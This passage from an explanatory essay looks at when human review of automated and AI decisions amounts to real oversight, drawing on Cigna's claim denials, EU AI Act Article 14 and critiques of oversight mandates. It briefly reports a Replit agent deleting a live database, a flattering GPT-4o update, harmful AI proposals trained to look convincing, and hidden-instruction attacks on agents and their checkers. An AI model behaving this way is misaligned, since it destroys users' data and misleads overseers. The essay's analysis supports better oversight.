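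*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for people who approve agents' actions at banks, but cautions that the tests need protections for workers and safeguards against use as punishment. This caution is justified because a good reviewer can score badly by chance. If ten reviewers each face five seeded errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any given error, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them will miss two or more and look much worse than the rest.

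Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it is also an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. The designer can add only errors that someone has thought of, so a high score is weaker evidence that reviewers will catch new kinds of error.

### Signs in the approval log

Between tests, the designer can look for warning signs in the log of reviewers' decisions.

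| Sign | What may indicate careless review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approval comes faster than anyone could read the request | A long time may mean that the request was waiting in a queue |
| Edits | Reviewers stop changing requests | The agent may have improved |
| Refusals | Reviewers almost never refuse | Nearly all requests may be harmless |
| Repeated cases | A reviewer gives different answers to the same request | Someone who approves everything is perfectly consistent |

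The program should measure decision time from when the reviewer opens the request. Yu and colleagues found that the median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the reviewers wrote fewer comments. The reviewers were probably taking longer to start, not reading more carefully. A 200-word request takes about 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a series of three-second approvals is a strong sign that the reviewer isn't reading the requests.

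When reviewers see the same requests twice, the rate at which their answers match needs to be compared with chance. Someone who approves a random 97% of requests will give the same answer twice about 94% of the time. A more useful test is to repeat requests that a reviewer once refused and see whether the reviewer refuses them again.

Hsu and colleagues would use such signs to decide how much autonomy an agent has in practice. If the settings require a person to approve every important action but the log shows reflexive approval, they would classify the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when needed.

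### Insurance claims decided in seconds

At the American health insurer Cigna, decision times exposed nominal review, in which a person formally makes a decision but hardly examines the case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the rejection. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors submitted the rejections in batches, without opening the patients' files.

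Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple matching to speed up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, and didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for that treatment, though. If the matching rules were right, most of the rejections may have been correct, and the average review time of 1.2 seconds doesn't show how many were wrong. But a doctor can't consider in that time whether a patient's circumstances justify an exception, so the signature added almost nothing to the program's decision.

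## What a human step contributes to the oversight of AI

A person can supply answers to an automated system without overseeing it. Cigna's doctors had the authority to overrule the program but no time to find out whether they should. Galaxy Zoo volunteers have no authority over the catalogue, although they can study an image for as long as they like.

### Inputs and overseers

A person who supplies a score or a label is an input to the system. The program combines their answer with other people's, and someone else's rules determine what happens next. An overseer, by contrast, can ask why the system did something, change what it does next, and stop it.

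People who rate a chatbot's answers can have a large effect on the model, but the developer decides which answers they see, how much their choices count and when to release the result. This limit matters most when a rater thinks the system itself is at fault. Suppose a rater is comparing two answers that both recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. The rater can pick the less dangerous one, and training will then make similar answers slightly more common. But if the rater thinks the company shouldn't release the chatbot at all, the rating interface has no option for saying so.

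One person can also have both roles. The potter's clicks are inputs to the search for a vase, but the potter can also change the mutation rate, end the search or throw every design away.

To oversee a system, a person needs five things:

- Information: they can see what the system has done or is about to do, and the facts they need to judge it.
- Competence: they can tell a good result from a bad one.
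- Time: they can examine each case properly before they have to answer.
- Authority: they can refuse, correct or stop the system, and nobody simply works around them.
- Independence: they can form their own view before the system influences it, and they don't lose pay or status by refusing.

Lacking even one of these can make the others useless. The table applies them to people from earlier examples.

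| Person | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder user | The pictures on the screen | Complete, since only their taste counts | Unlimited | Over their own search | High |
| Galaxy Zoo volunteer | One image | Good, except on misleading images | Unlimited | None over the catalogue | High |
| Feedback rater | Two answers, often without the facts behind them | Weaker on long or technical answers | Often a few minutes | None over training or release | The developer or a contractor pays them |
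| Approver of agents' actions | A command or a summary | Depends on the task | Often seconds | Can block one action | They want the work finished |
| Radiologist in the MASAI trial | The whole mammogram and the AI's score | High | About 72 seconds, at 50 mammograms an hour | Decides whether to recall the patient | They see the AI's score from the start |

The Picbreeder user does well because the task is so undemanding, as nobody else has to accept the chosen picture. Among the people whose decisions affect others, the radiologist comes closest to being an overseer, but only of individual cases. A radiologist who notices that the software keeps missing one type of cancer can correct the result for each patient, but only the screening programme can withdraw the software. If radiologists have no way to report the pattern, the programme may never learn about it.

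### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. A provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

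The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

This list covers information and authority well. Article 26 partly covers competence by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* makes a similar point and adds that human oversight isn't meant to deal with every risk. Article 14 doesn't mention how much time an overseer should have, or whether they should form a view before seeing the system's answer. A regulator could argue that oversight without enough time isn't "effective", but the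 article sets no minimum.

The article also requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might try to satisfy this with a warning in the manual. The article doesn't require evidence that overseers catch the system's mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily measure whether oversight is effective. A test seeded with known errors could measure part of this.

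Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person notices 80% of false matches. One person would let 20% through, but two judging independently would let through only 4%. The confirmations need to be separate because 20% would still get through if the second person always copied the first.

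Even separate checks won't catch a lookalike who would fool anyone, just as extra votes don't help when an image is misleading. The two checkers can also be close colleagues, because Recital 73 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the people an error could harm most may not get the second check.

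Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them nine days before that date by publishing Regulation 2026/1744, according to the National Law Review. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

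### Human involvement in military decisions

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions, though in less detail than the EU. Governments have been even vaguer about weapons. On 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the agreement to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also describing it as a rule that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved.

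A commitment to human involvement in military decisions can mean very different things. A commander who approves an operation is involved in launching it, even if software then selects 300 targets that nobody checks. An officer who has ten seconds to confirm each target is involved in every decision, but has little chance of noticing a mistake. Bessent didn't define "involved" or "major". In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

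An earlier understanding was narrower and clearer. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports the White House's announcement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding specifies which decision a person must control, but leaves open how much that person may rely on an AI system's warning of an attack.

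### What a required decision can protect

People may know things that the system doesn't, as the shop's manager did about the replacement lamps. Wang and colleagues base their case for human approval on this kind of knowledge, arguing that an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and that even a perfect model can't supply what the user never mentioned. They also warn that an attacker who misleads an agent with hidden instructions may be able to mislead the model that checks the agent in the same way.

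Requiring a human decision can also protect the people it affects. Someone who loses a benefit can ask a named official for reasons, and a court can examine them. The requirement also slows the system down. A faulty program could cut off 10,000 people's benefits in a minute, but officials who spent five minutes on each case would need 833 working hours, and complaints would probably arrive long before they finished.

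The evidence that people contribute useful knowledge is stronger than the evidence that their approval protects anyone. Agents do better when they can ask about unclear instructions, but the testers in Anthropic's approval study refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Cigna's use of doctors formally assigned responsibility but did not slow the program much. A law that requires a human decision therefore also needs to require enough time to make it.

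Wang and colleagues also appeal to industry practice. In April 2026 they wrote that none of the 21 systems they studied, including Claude Code, trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made a language model's judgement the default in Claude Code.

### When approval becomes an excuse

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows the rule, because the requirement makes flawed systems easier to adopt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

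Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that flags 10% of honest claimants as suspected fraudsters. Without human review, the agency would have to defend that error rate. With review, it can tell critics that an official makes the final decision, even if officials confirm nearly every flag. The software stays in use, and the agency has less reason to fix it. Officials may also have little chance to do better, because overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green notes in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025). In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out that organisations introduce algorithms to make up for people's shortcomings and then ask people to correct the algorithms.

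Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. MASAI suggests that researchers can collect such evidence, since the radiologists often disagreed with the software and the trial measured the results for patients. The trial counts against any claim that human review always fails, but it fits Green's proposal well. The claim that review makes bad systems acceptable is harder to test, because that would take examples of agencies that would have abandoned a system if they hadn't been able to promise human review.

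In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that after an accident, the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her view, blaming that person protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators had the authority to intervene but lacked the information they needed. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and over a third of its uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began and had kept the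 reactor running.

Elish's article opens with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis, but Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

Elish chose accidents in which the blame seemed misplaced, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced. But approval gates make it easy to blame the wrong person. If the commands in Anthropic's study had been real, the log would have listed 910 people as having authorised something dangerous. A designer can make the record fairer by storing what each approver saw, how long they had and how many requests came before. An investigator could then tell whether the approver was careless or nobody could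 have judged the request.

### Fewer decisions, or earlier ones

Automated checks can relieve approvers by deciding routine actions, so that people can save their attention for high-stakes ones. Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and Wang and colleagues also favour combining automated filtering with human judgement on selected actions. Hsu and colleagues argue that if software limits what an agent can do and the agent reliably stops in a safe state, running it without human approval may even be safer than depending on a person to take over after they have stopped paying attention.

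This arrangement leaves people with the hardest cases and little practice at handling them. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who were used to automated flight, let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. Elish includes this crash among the cases in which operators took the blame. Someone who approves three high-stakes requests a month may be just as unprepared, though they will usually have more than a few minutes to respond. Seeded tests could give reviewers practice.

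The check also has to identify which actions are high-stakes. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. If a system had relied on it to choose what people see, nobody would have seen those commands.

Another approach is to take people out of individual decisions. They set the rules in advance, audit a sample of the results and stop the system if something is wrong. This gives them more time and authority than an approver has. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, reviewing each one for 30 seconds takes about 83 hours. Two people could split a random sample of 200 decisions, spend five minutes on each and finish in just over eight hours.

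If the system's error rate jumped from 1% to 5%, that sample would contain about ten errors instead of two, which the auditors would probably notice. By then, the system would have made about 400 extra mistakes that day. That many mistakes may be acceptable when the system is filing emails, but not when it is deciding whom to arrest. The audit would also probably miss a rare disaster, since each decision has only a 2% chance of being sampled.

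Setting rules in advance also has risks. Wang and colleagues report that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 because its settings gave it access to live systems during development. Stopping a system also takes time, and OpenAI needed several days to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update.

Auditors need independence too, especially if the organisation they work for profits from the system. Hsu and colleagues propose that qualified outsiders run the tests for the highest level of assurance. They also want the results to expire when a change to the model, its tools or its permissions could affect its behaviour.

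A sensible system would probably use both audits and human approval. Audits suit frequent, reversible decisions, because mistakes show up in a sample and someone can correct them. Rare, irreversible decisions are better suited to approval, provided the approver can understand them.

### When the person can't judge the output

Sometimes an approver can't tell a good output from a bad one, however long they look. Suppose an AI system proposes changes to the software that controls a power grid, and none of the company's engineers can follow how they work. If 5% of such proposals are harmful, the value of approval depends on which ones the engineers refuse:

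| Harmful proposals refused | Harmless proposals refused | Harmful share of approved proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% |

In the first row, the engineers understand enough to remove more than half of the harmful proposals, and approval makes the system safer. In the second row, they refuse at random, so an approved proposal is as risky as one that nobody reviewed. The last row is possible if harmful proposals look better than harmless ones, as they might after training that rewards whatever convinces people. Approval then makes the system slightly less safe while giving everyone more confidence in it.

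More time or authority won't help these engineers, but tests may give them something they can judge. They could run the new software on a copy of the grid, try it in one small district, and check that they can restore the old version within minutes. For some work, a program can check the result. A mathematician who can't follow a long proof can have software verify every step, and then only has to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Well-tested AI assistants can also point out errors, as they do for people reviewing code.

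The engineers can also refuse a proposal without understanding it, on the grounds that the company shouldn't run software it can't test or reverse. This authority is valuable only if refusing is a realistic option, which it may not be if competitors already use similar systems or the old software no longer works.

If an engineer approves a change without understanding it, they are accepting a risk on the basis of tests, and the decision should be logged that way. The entry "reviewed by an engineer" would lead others to believe that someone had understood the change.
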